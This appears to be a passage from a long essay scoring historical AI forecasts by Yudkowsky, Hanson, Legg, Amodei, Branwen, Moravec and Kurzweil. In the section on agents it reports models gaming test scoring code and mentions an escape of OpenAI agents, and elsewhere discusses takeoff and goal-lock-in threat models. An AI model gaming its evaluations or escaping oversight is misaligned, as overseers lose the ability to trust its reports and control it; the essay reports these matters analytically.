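Yudkowsky's defenders answer that better methods mattered just as much. One reply to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that researchers given modern chips in 2008 would still have had to invent the transformer and everything that makes it work, whereas researchers given the key papers instead might have got a long way with the hardware they had. This is a good argument that hardware was not sufficient, but it is much weaker support for the idea of a basement project. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so even with perfect instructions it would have needed more than nine years to train GPT-3.

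Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, and a laptop can run a small one. But GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations to produce a token. A desktop computer from 1996, at perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have taken about an hour per token, if it could have held the model. Yudkowsky has since said that AI's dependence on compute reflects researchers' limitations, not a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, but nobody can check that until someone finds a much more efficient design.

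For a while, the evidence about data seemed more favorable to Yudkowsky. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published that year by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky argued that centuries of human knowledge about Go had turned out to be worthless to the program. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against AlphaGo, but only because reality "held a more extreme position than I did". Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content.

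Hanson's reply held up better over the next few years. Go has exact rules, and a program can play itself millions of times. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map, had to start from human games. Language models depend much more heavily on human writing than that program did on human games. In 2008 Hanson had written that an AI would need some way to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated content, which describes well what training on the internet achieves. Yudkowsky also expected his AI to absorb the internet, but only after it had become intelligent enough to understand what it read, whereas language models became capable by absorbing it.

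Yudkowsky did best on generality. He argued that an AI able to replace a human biologist would need a whole mind, and so could learn many other jobs. Today's models do work across many fields. He later said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued to Hanson, but the 2023 reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise well and couldn't find one. Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting broad ability, but not for predicting that something as simple as a transformer would achieve it.

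The success of one general design also undermined Yudkowsky's case for a single winner. Because the AI projects of 2008 were incompatible, he had concluded that any improvement would stay with the AI that made it. Hanson replied that new technologies often begin in a confusion of styles and then settle on one, as cars did. AI developers settled on the transformer, and a better way to train one can help almost all of them. But they still can't easily combine what two separately trained models have learned, as several replies to the review pointed out. The cost of training has also kept the lead with a few large companies, fewer than Hanson's argument suggested.

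Forecasts about the pace of progress are harder to score. Some abilities have arrived abruptly. In about two years, AI went from never having beaten a professional Go player to far surpassing them all, and scores on hard mathematics problems more than doubled within nine months of 2026. But companies achieved these gains by training a succession of models, and their rivals usually caught up. AI also became a big business well before AGI, though Todd still finds little effect on economic output. This is already very different from a scenario in which AI hardly matters until the week it takes over.

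### The case that Hanson did worse

Hanson made some very bad predictions alongside his best ones. He admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat, the creator of Eurisko, had people type millions of facts about the world into a database. Hanson accepted Lenat's view that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people should therefore code knowledge by hand until the programs could read for themselves. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was so empty that it would not be dangerous even on a computer the size of the Moon. He was right, and Hanson had partly backed down by 2011. Hanson also thought the first human-level machines were slightly more likely to be emulations, which are detailed copies of scanned human brains, than AI programs. Brain emulation still looks as far off as it did then.

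Hanson's record suffers most from his claim that creating human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". Deep learning feeds data into a mathematical architecture, and it has come much closer to human-level intelligence than any approach Hanson preferred. One critic of the 2023 review argues that Hanson's theory implied deep learning couldn't work, because each skill would need its own custom engineering. If so, he was only loosely right about compute and data.

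The critic has a point, but Hanson's economic predictions were more specific than the critic suggests. He correctly predicted that designs would converge, that improvements would spread between competitors, and that old methods would succeed once hardware became cheap enough. He understood the industry better than the technology. In 2008, a donor following Hanson's advice might have funded more hand-coding of facts, and one following Yudkowsky's might have funded a few brilliant theorists, but neither would have had much reason to fund neural networks.

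"Right about speed, wrong about shape" therefore describes the debate poorly. Yudkowsky was wrong about much of the shape, though right about AI's generality. His forecast of speed was about a takeoff, which has not happened yet. Since 2012, AI has improved faster than most people expected, but through enormous investment in compute, a route he had given little weight. Crediting him with that speed confuses a forecast of what an AI will do after it passes a threshold with a forecast of how soon it will get there.

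Others close to Yudkowsky adjusted earlier than he did. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, a participant says that the easiest and fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow AI programs. In a later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had made something like a prediction of it. But he still doubted that a similar network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, would match a person.

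### Agents, oracles and language models

Yudkowsky also predicted that, by default, careless researchers would build an AI whose goals drifted as it rewrote itself, until it became clever enough to lock in whatever goals it had by then. He thought those goals would probably have little to do with human welfare. For example, if its makers had tried to teach it to value happiness by rewarding it for pictures of smiling people, it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

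In this view, AI is an agent, a system that acts on the world to achieve goals. The main alternative was an oracle, which only answers questions. Yudkowsky reported in 2012 that Nick Bostrom viewed oracles much more favourably than he did.

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it looked more like an oracle, answering a question and waiting for the next one. It could also explain why filling the galaxy with smiley faces would not make people happy, years before any AI could carry out a long plan. Nothing in the 2008 debate prepared readers for a machine that would understand human values so well while it was still so limited in other ways. Yudkowsky's defenders fairly point out that he never doubted a superintelligence could understand people, and worried instead that it would not care about them. Even so, it matters that the understanding came first. He wrote that English sentences such as "make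 people happy" could not describe a safe AI's values, and developers now have systems that can interpret such sentences sensibly and discuss the difficult cases.

The oracle period was short, because customers wanted AI to do work as well as answer questions. Companies turned language models into agents and began to train them by rewarding success at tasks, which pushes a model to pursue results rather than only imitate human writing. In June 2025 METR reported that recent models sometimes got impossibly high scores on its tests by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When METR asked them about it, the models answered that this was not what the user wanted. This is a small example of the gap between understanding and caring that Yudkowsky had in mind, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in May 2026 was a much larger one.

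These incidents make the picture of AI as an agent look much more accurate than it did in 2022, but they fall short of the relentless optimiser imagined in 2008. A model that cheats on one test may follow its instructions faithfully on the next, and its behaviour still depends heavily on how people train and prompt it. No AI is known to have made its own goals permanent, and developers still retrain and replace their models. So far, training on human text seems to have made AI less alien than Yudkowsky expected, though it is unclear how much of that will last as companies rely more on training that rewards results.

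### What only a takeoff can settle

Yudkowsky's central claim, that AI will improve explosively once it can do AI research, is only now becoming testable. A slightly more general version of his equation shows what the two men really disagreed about:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = c\,y^{k}$$

Here c is a constant and k measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If k is 1, growth is exponential. If k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and y would reach infinity on a definite date. In practice, it would grow faster and faster until it hit some physical limit. Yudkowsky was in effect betting that k was well above 1. Hanson was betting that everything else research needs, such as hardware, experiments and other people's discoveries, would keep k down.

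AI's growing share of AI research is the strongest recent evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's research tasks, which shows that AI is beginning to improve AI. METR concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, which suggests that Claude's work has already made a difference. But a single doubling of speed is compatible with any value of k. The better models might double the speed again, or researchers might end up mostly waiting for more chips.

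The same uncertainty affects whether one developer could end up far ahead of the rest. If AI's capability doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead has AI about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's AI eight times as capable. The close competition of recent years is therefore evidence against a single small team pulling far ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that the leaders will stay close during a takeoff.

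*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of takeoff matters for safety. A slow takeoff would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level and to involve governments, while a sudden one would come with little warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky about this, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its recent growth rate, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double.

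## Shane Legg and the OpenAI scaling researchers

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about much in 2008, but neither expected neural networks to lead to AGI. Shane Legg did, and he also worried about what AGI might do. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, then worked among neuroscientists at University College London and cofounded DeepMind in 2010.

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog each year, and for about a decade his main prediction had been roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In December 2009 he tried to be more precise. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% probability that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He added that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

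### What the forecast implied

Two years later Legg said that his prediction was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. His most likely year and his mean are enough to reconstruct such a curve. Counting from the start of 2010, they are 15 and 18 years away, so

$$e^{\mu-\sigma^2} = 15, \qquad e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2} = 18$$

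where μ and σ set the curve's centre and width on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is 16.9 years, which falls close to the start of 2027. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645σ), or about 1.77, gives the ends of the 90% range: 9.6 and 30 years, or roughly 2019 to 2040.

That range ends four years later than the one Legg had published. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The middle of his forecast hardly changed, but he never settled on how much probability to give late dates.

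The reconstructed curve puts half of its probability before 2027, so as of December 2026 the forecast has neither succeeded nor failed. Legg has barely changed his date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that by late 2025 he gave even odds that an AI would handle the mental tasks most people typically perform by 2028. He expected AI to match the full range of human ability, including new scientific theories, three to six years after that. If he had kept the 2009 curve and only struck out the years that had passed without AGI, his median at the end of 2025 would have been late 2030, so he had become slightly more optimistic than that curve implied.

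Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, made the best objection in the first comment under the 2009 post. He asked whether people as clever and well informed as Legg would give similar dates. If they wouldn't, Shulman argued, Legg needed a good explanation for the disagreement before he could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI design and computing trends together, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted this sample was probably biased. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who knew both AI and neuroscience and strongly disagreed with Legg. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," then dismissed cognitive science as shaky and speculative.

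Shulman was right that Legg had not justified his confidence, and AGI arriving in 2030 would not change that. But unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, Legg put most of his probability on dates that look reasonable seventeen years later.

### Computers and brains

Legg had two main reasons for his date. The first was a graph of the speed of the fastest supercomputers over the previous fifty years. He extended the line to 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The fastest machine of 2020 reached about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ on the standard test, and none passed 10¹⁸ until 2022, so his forecast was too high by roughly a factor of two, or early by two years. Supercomputers are still far short of 10²⁰ on that test, although the largest AI data centres exceed it in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

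Legg's observations about graphics cards were more useful than the graph. He noted that a desktop computer with two good cards could already perform about 10¹³ operations a second, and he had read that such cards sped up the training of deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, about a hundredfold. Less than three years later, Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their image network on two graphics cards.

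Legg's second reason was that neuroscientists were working out how the brain learns. He thought they already understood the outline of its reinforcement learning, which is how an animal or a program learns from rewards. In the version he described, called temporal difference learning, the learner compares each prediction of future reward with the next one and adjusts itself to shrink the gap. When he asked leading researchers whether they would understand this system within ten years, they told him they nearly did already. He expected AGI designers to borrow heavily from it.

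He was much less hopeful about the cortex, the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. He thought neuroscientists' work on it would contribute little to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would instead produce a substitute within ten years, a layered model that could learn to generate sequences. His candidates were deep belief networks and three other techniques.

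The part of this reasoning about computing held up well. Branwen observed in 2023 that most of DeepMind's brain-inspired research had been forgotten or abandoned, and that the transformer owed less to the brain than most designs did. But the guess about the cortex deserves more credit than Branwen gives it. By the end of 2019 OpenAI had released GPT-2, a layered model that learns to generate sequences. Legg had correctly described what such a model would do, though he was wrong about which designs would do it.

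Legg did not hold the scaling hypothesis, though. He concluded in 2009 that computing power would probably no longer be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He thought more compute would help mostly by making that search easier and letting researchers use inefficient methods.

In October 2023, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He said he had reasoned that if compute and data both grew exponentially for decades, the rewards for finding algorithms that could use them would keep growing, and sometime in the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. This account describes what happened very well, but it differs from his 2009 post, which discusses the brain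 at length and doesn't mention the growth of data. Legg may well have believed both versions, but only the one he wrote down in 2009 can count as a forecast.

Shane Legg's 2008 thesis provides early written support for one part of the tidier account. In it, he suggested measuring a machine's intelligence partly by how well it could fill in missing words in a text, which is close to how developers now train language models.

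At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted that an impressive "proto-AGI" would exist within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed, and it would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 there were learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one. DeepMind's Gato, a single network from 2022, came closest. It could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Some of Legg's defenders say that someone could have built such a system in 2019 with enough effort. That is plausible, but Legg's forecast was that the system would exist by then.

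Legg's own company built Gato. He was helping to steer the field he was forecasting, so his accuracy reflects his influence as well as his insight. The same is true of the OpenAI researchers.

### How OpenAI came to bet on scale

Dario Amodei came to AI later than Legg. By 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing, but the AI of the time seemed nowhere near what they described. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), that the 2012 image network changed his mind. He joined a team at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, that had plenty of data and graphics cards and was trying to build the best possible speech recognition system.

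Amodei was new to the field, so he tried the simplest experiments. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data, and each time the results improved in a consistent pattern. At first he thought the pattern was peculiar to speech recognition. Then, just before OpenAI opened in December 2015, he met Ilya Sutskever, a coauthor of the 2012 image paper, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general. Over the next two years he saw it again in robotics and in the video game Dota.

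He suggests others missed it because of how they worked. A young academic has to invent something new, and someone working on robots sees a shortage of data and decides scaling doesn't work in robotics. He also says his own interest in the question may have been random.

In early 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that he had set out his view in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued that clever new methods matter little compared with about seven things: the amount of compute; the quantity of data; its quality and breadth; the length of training; a goal for the model that stays useful at any scale, such as predicting the next word or winning a game; and two technical conditions that keep the arithmetic stable. He may have the date slightly wrong, since he also recalls that the first GPT model had just come out, and OpenAI released it in June 2018.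 Either way, the document was an early and fairly exact description of what the leading companies went on to do.

Amodei says that in 2019 he gave scaling about a 50% chance of working, and was claiming only that it was much more likely to work than anyone else thought. After GPT-3, he wondered whether to stop enlarging models and add more reinforcement learning instead, and the further gains from size surprised him.

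In 2018 he and several colleagues published *AI and Compute*, which found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Later measurements put the doubling time at six to ten months. From 2018 to 2025, doubling every 3.4 months would multiply compute by about 27 million, compared with about 16,000 for doubling every six months and about 340 for doubling every ten.

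Some readers took OpenAI's figure as a reason to expect slow progress. At that rate, a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so they reasoned that the trend would have to break, and that enthusiasm for AI would collapse unless AGI came first. Their logic was sound, but compute grew more slowly than OpenAI had said, so the trend could last longer, and AI improved quickly anyway. People who had ignored the calculation and simply expected fast progress made better forecasts than people who had done it carefully.

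The scaling laws that Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues published in January 2020 were a much stronger basis for a forecast. Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, whose training extended the trend well beyond the models they had measured. The best fit to the new results was

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. The exponent had barely changed from January's −0.050, so anyone who had trusted the earlier formula would have predicted GPT-3's loss quite accurately.

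Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him were among the first to recognise this regularity, in 2019 and 2020. That is fair, although a Baidu team had published similar curves in 2017. OpenAI stood out by spending millions of dollars on the assumption that the curve would continue, but nobody there could predict what the resulting model would be able to do. Amodei has said that the loss was predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but that he could not tell in advance when a model would learn arithmetic or programming.

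### Branwen's essay and its sequel

Most researchers paid little attention to GPT-3 when it appeared. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) argued that they had missed the most important result in the field. He had expected a smaller model and thought the returns to size would be shrinking by then. Instead, GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, had much the same design, and had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples.

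Branwen's explanation starts with the difficulty of predicting text, which he measures in bits per character, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell whole words brings it down to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People need about 0.7, and Branwen thought the best models were still more than 0.4 bits above that.

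Nearly everything that looks like intelligence has to come from closing this last small gap. A model that always picks the right pronoun for someone called Janelle improves its average by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. Remembering whether someone in a story is dead, or that ice cream put in a freezer won't melt, improves the average even less. But no simple trick will get all such cases right, so a model trained hard enough to predict well must eventually learn how the world works.

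Branwen admitted that this had never convinced him before GPT-3. He reasoned that many methods would produce intelligence in theory, but only with a computer larger than the universe. The necessary text might not exist, or the model might keep memorising trivia forever. He had been highly sceptical when he became interested in AI in 2004, but thought the evidence had improved every year since 2010. He also knew of nobody who had predicted numerically that abilities like GPT-3's would appear at that size.

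Branwen's essay contains at least one mistake. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he calculated the first figure in bits and took the second from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the same units as GPT-3's, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so it fell by only about a quarter. If anything, this makes his point more striking, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the same new abilities.

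Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reviewed the theory and made predictions for 2023 and 2024, which he has since annotated. He was right that scaling would succeed next at video generation, and that developers would stop making models of the standard design ever larger and instead train such models on more data. He suggested that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden jump, which looks very good now. He expected no major progress in self-driving cars, but by May 2024 the robotaxi company Waymo was selling more than 50,000 rides a week. The successor to Gato that he had hoped for never appeared.

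He says his worst miss was predicting that the big technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and those companies rushed to copy it. In 2020 he had also thought that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. Both times he misjudged the companies despite understanding the technology. He gave no probabilities in 2022, but his list of predictions was specific enough to be proven wrong, and he has not removed the errors.

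### Why DeepMind did not build GPT-3

DeepMind could have afforded to train GPT-3. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017, about half as much as GPT-3 would need. Branwen argues that DeepMind didn't build it because its leaders held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis. In his account, they expected to reach AGI by reproducing the brain module by module. Each module could grow very large, but researchers first had to invent it and get it working. They would study memory, exploration and planning in simple games, combine the pieces, and perhaps reach the intelligence of a rat before that of a person. Branwen guessed in 2020 that this would take another decade or two.

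Branwen described this strategy with a phrase Legg himself had used in 2009, about compute as a more powerful tool for finding algorithms. Legg, who had made the best early forecast of when AGI would arrive, had therefore co-founded a company that missed the most important step towards it. OpenAI had less money and fewer people than DeepMind, and Branwen thought it had little to lose by betting on scale, because it could never have beaten DeepMind using the same method.

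This account comes from an outsider who favored one side, and it makes DeepMind's approach look worse than it was. DeepMind moved quickly towards scaling after GPT-3, and some of its older ideas have returned. Legg told Patel in 2023 that language models were answering without first working through the problem, and would need to reason step by step and search through possibilities to go beyond their training data. The next year OpenAI released a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Amodei now says that reinforcement learning also improves steadily with more compute. The most successful approach so far has been to train a giant text model first, as OpenAI did, and then use something closer to DeepMind's training by reward.

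### What they said about danger

Legg ended a talk in London on Halloween 2009 with a forecast of danger. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s, and those with promising results to get access to the world's largest computers. An almost human-level algorithm might then suddenly become superintelligent. Meanwhile, there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that is reliably safe however intelligent it becomes.

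The designs turned out less brain-like than Legg expected, and no sudden jump has happened. But promising methods did get vastly more compute, and there was no such theory by the early 2020s, nor is there one now.

Legg did not think the Singularity Institute would solve the problem. In 2009 he wrote that the institute seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that the only hope of safety was a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design. He said that betting everything on one such project "spells almost certain failure". He thought the institute should act more like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, while developing general ideas about safety in the background until one team got close. In 2011 he added that nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract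 analysis of its dangers was bound to be unreliable.

Legg still took the danger seriously. In the same 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. Asked about the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrived, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Amodei is harder to classify. Legg recalls talking with him about AGI safety on and off since about 2005. In 2016 Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with accidents such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase or cheats to earn its reward. But Branwen reads Amodei's remarks from 2013 as saying that neural networks would probably have no goals of their own, or would be easy to confine to answering questions. If Branwen is right, Amodei was less worried about the danger than Legg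 was at the time.

There is little early evidence that Sutskever was concerned about AI risk. He was one of two people who signed OpenAI's founding announcement in December 2015, which warned that human-level AI could do immense damage if people built or used it badly. He did not make controlling such AI his main work until 2023.

### Three ways to count

Whether the AI risk community foresaw deep learning depends heavily on whether these men belonged to it.

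| Who counts | Legg | Amodei | Sutskever | Record on the path to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who voiced serious concern before 2020 | In | In | Arguable | Some of the best forecasts, and some of the worst |
| People whose main work was risk | Out | Borderline | Out | Mostly weak, with a few exceptions |
| Risk organisations only | Out | Out | Out | Early attention, poor foresight |

The community looks best under the first rule. In his 2020 essay, Branwen named five people who in 2010 could have predicted the next decade's progress: Legg, Amodei, Sutskever, Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Two or three of the five had expressed serious concern by 2020, a remarkable share for what was then a fringe worry. Amodei should probably not be on the list, since by his own account he was unimpressed with AI until 2012. But the first rule also counts Yudkowsky and everyone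 on LessWrong who shared his low opinion of neural networks. It also doesn't separate the community from mainstream experts, because Legg, Amodei and Sutskever were all AI researchers.

Under the second rule, the verdict depends on very few people. Legg spent his career trying to build AGI. Amodei first led safety work at OpenAI and then directed all of its research, so he could be counted either way. Paul Christiano clearly counts. He argued in 2016 that AGI might come from scaling up existing methods and that safety researchers should prepare for this. Many of his colleagues did not prepare for it. When GPT-3 appeared, one LessWrong reader complained that much of the field's work would help make a hypothetical kind of AI safe, not the kind companies were building. Research plans are good evidence of what people expect, because they take years of effort.

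Under the third rule, little remains except early attention. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch recognised Legg's talent with a $10,000 prize, but it did not adopt his views on neural networks and planned instead to code a mind by hand.

The fairest rule is one that someone could have applied before the results came in. Someone in 2010 who wanted the views of people worried about AI would have gone to the Singularity Institute or Bostrom, not to the blog of Legg, a young researcher in London, which favours the narrower rules. But Legg wrote under his 2009 post that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet, and left AGI out of their papers for fear of looking like cranks. A rule based on public roles could therefore miss some worried experts with good judgement.

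Even the most generous rule doesn't show that worrying about AI made anyone better at forecasting it. Legg reasoned from trends in computing and discoveries about the brain, and Amodei from experiments on speech. The influence may have run mostly from forecasts to worry, since a person who expects AGI in 2025 has much more reason to worry about it than one who expects it in 2150.

In 2020, Branwen went further and argued that mainstream researchers' comments on AI risk were meaningless, because they had no working theory of AI progress and would have said the same soothing things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. That is a good reason to be less reassured by those comments, but it isn't independent evidence of danger.

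If we credit AI risk thinkers as a group with Legg's date, we must also count his estimate of the danger, "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and his doubts about abstract theories of AI safety. The group's record then cannot lend much support to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, because the member with the best early forecast did not share it.

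## People outside the AI risk community who forecast scaling

Ray Kurzweil, whom both Legg and Amodei had read, expected computers to match people by 2029 and mostly welcomed the prospect. If optimists forecast AI progress as well as people who feared it, then worry about AI can't explain the good forecasts. A likelier explanation is that both groups trusted computing power to keep growing.

### Moravec and the speed of the brain

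Hans Moravec was already making this kind of forecast in the 1970s. At Stanford, he was programming a camera-guided vehicle to avoid obstacles, and the computer took several minutes to process each picture. He concluded that AI's main problem was slow machines. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that human vision applied about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image every second. A typical AI laboratory's computer needed at least 160 seconds to apply one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on how often the brain's neurons could switch on and off, also put computers roughly a million times behind the brain.

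Moravec expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper within ten years, so that a million dollars would buy enough to match a brain. He thought that if software kept pace, machines could begin to think as well as people by the late 1980s. This was as badly wrong as Yudkowsky's forecast of 2001, but the prevailing view was wrong too. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only a few theoretical breakthroughs.

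Between the early 1970s and the late 1990s, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's speed from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second, and his date moved from the 1980s to about 2030. The waiting time in a forecast like his is

$$T = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{pB}\right)$$

where N is the number of operations a second the machine needs, B is the budget, p is the speed that one dollar buys today, and d is the time p takes to double. If d is eighteen months, raising N a hundredfold adds about ten years. Moravec's assumptions about money mattered more. In 1974 he had imagined a national project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the 1990s he was waiting for a $1,000 computer. Cutting the budget a millionfold adds about thirty years.

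In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec expected machines to match people within forty years. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of the book, he thought this would take at least ten trillion calculations a second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI in about 2010. That is a harsh reading, because 2010 was Moravec's date for the supercomputer.

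The supercomputer arrived earlier than forecast. By 2004, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that ran ten trillion operations a second, for about $6 million. But nobody knew how to make such a machine think, and it would have needed about a thousand years to train GPT-3.

### Running a mind and training one

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gave the fullest version of the argument. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work is equivalent to a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second. As a check, Moravec calculated that the chess computer Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of this power when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and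 he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess.

He predicted that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030. In 2022, a $1,600 graphics card could perform about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. The forecast was very good if graphics cards count, though they are less flexible than the general-purpose computers he had in mind.

Moravec wrongly assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap hardware, since nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to produce one artificial person when real people were plentiful. Yet in the same paper he explained that factories might use computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own to process large sets of training data, then copy the results into any number of robots. This is close to how AI companies now work, and it undermines his argument about cost, because a company that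 can copy what it has trained can use the expensive computer to produce as many artificial workers as customers will pay for.

A computer matching Moravec's estimate for the brain would take about a century to train GPT-3, while one a thousand times faster would take about five weeks. Moravec had described the big training computer but did not ask when somebody would have a reason to buy it. Brain-based forecasts after 2020 tried to estimate the cost of training separately.

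His emphasis on affordable hardware fits 2012 better than 2020. The two graphics cards behind Krizhevsky's 2012 image network listed for $500 each, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out, while GPT-3 cost millions in 2020.

### Robots first, conversation last

Moravec's forecasts were least accurate about robotics, his own field. He compared AI to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would reach movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. In 1999 he expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with lizard-like minds could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By his figures the computers of 2010 were fast enough, but the robots did not appear. Language models then learned to hold a conversation long before any robot could reliably tidy a house. They learned this in data centres, although Moravec had thought that a machine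 must move around to learn about the world.

Moravec also did not foresee deep learning. In a published exchange about the 1998 paper, he said that more specialised designs seemed much better than neural networks for robots, although Branwen's essay lists him among the "diehard connectionists", meaning people who believed in neural networks when few others did. He did foresee that programs would learn more of their content as computers got faster, which had already happened in handwriting and speech recognition.

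Robin Hanson made the best challenge in that exchange, ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec estimated that cutting 1,000 researchers to ten would bring the necessary computing power six years sooner, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error to use it. He added that "Microsoft or someone else" might decide to give its researchers much more computing power, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI.

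Hanson also argued that much of AI was limited by a lack of knowledge, not computing speed. Moravec replied that intuition needed both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He described well what was missing, but neither man suggested getting the knowledge by training a network on the world's text.

Moravec largely welcomed a future that most of the AI risk community would call a catastrophe, and he thought it likely. In 1978 he wrote that people would "simply be outclassed" however benevolent the machines were, and that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He thought this might not be so bad, because the machines would be humanity's descendants and could preserve what people cared about. He called trying to hold them back "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide".

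### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil extended the same reasoning by treating biological evolution, technology and computing as one accelerating process, with the falling price of computation as a main input (Armstrong and Sotala 2012, *How We're Predicting AI*). His best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it in writing will be unable to tell it from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on this.

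The bet is still open. Language models could pass five-minute versions of the test by 2025, but the bet requires hours of questioning. Kurzweil's date looks far more plausible than it did in 2002, when many AI researchers would have found it absurd.

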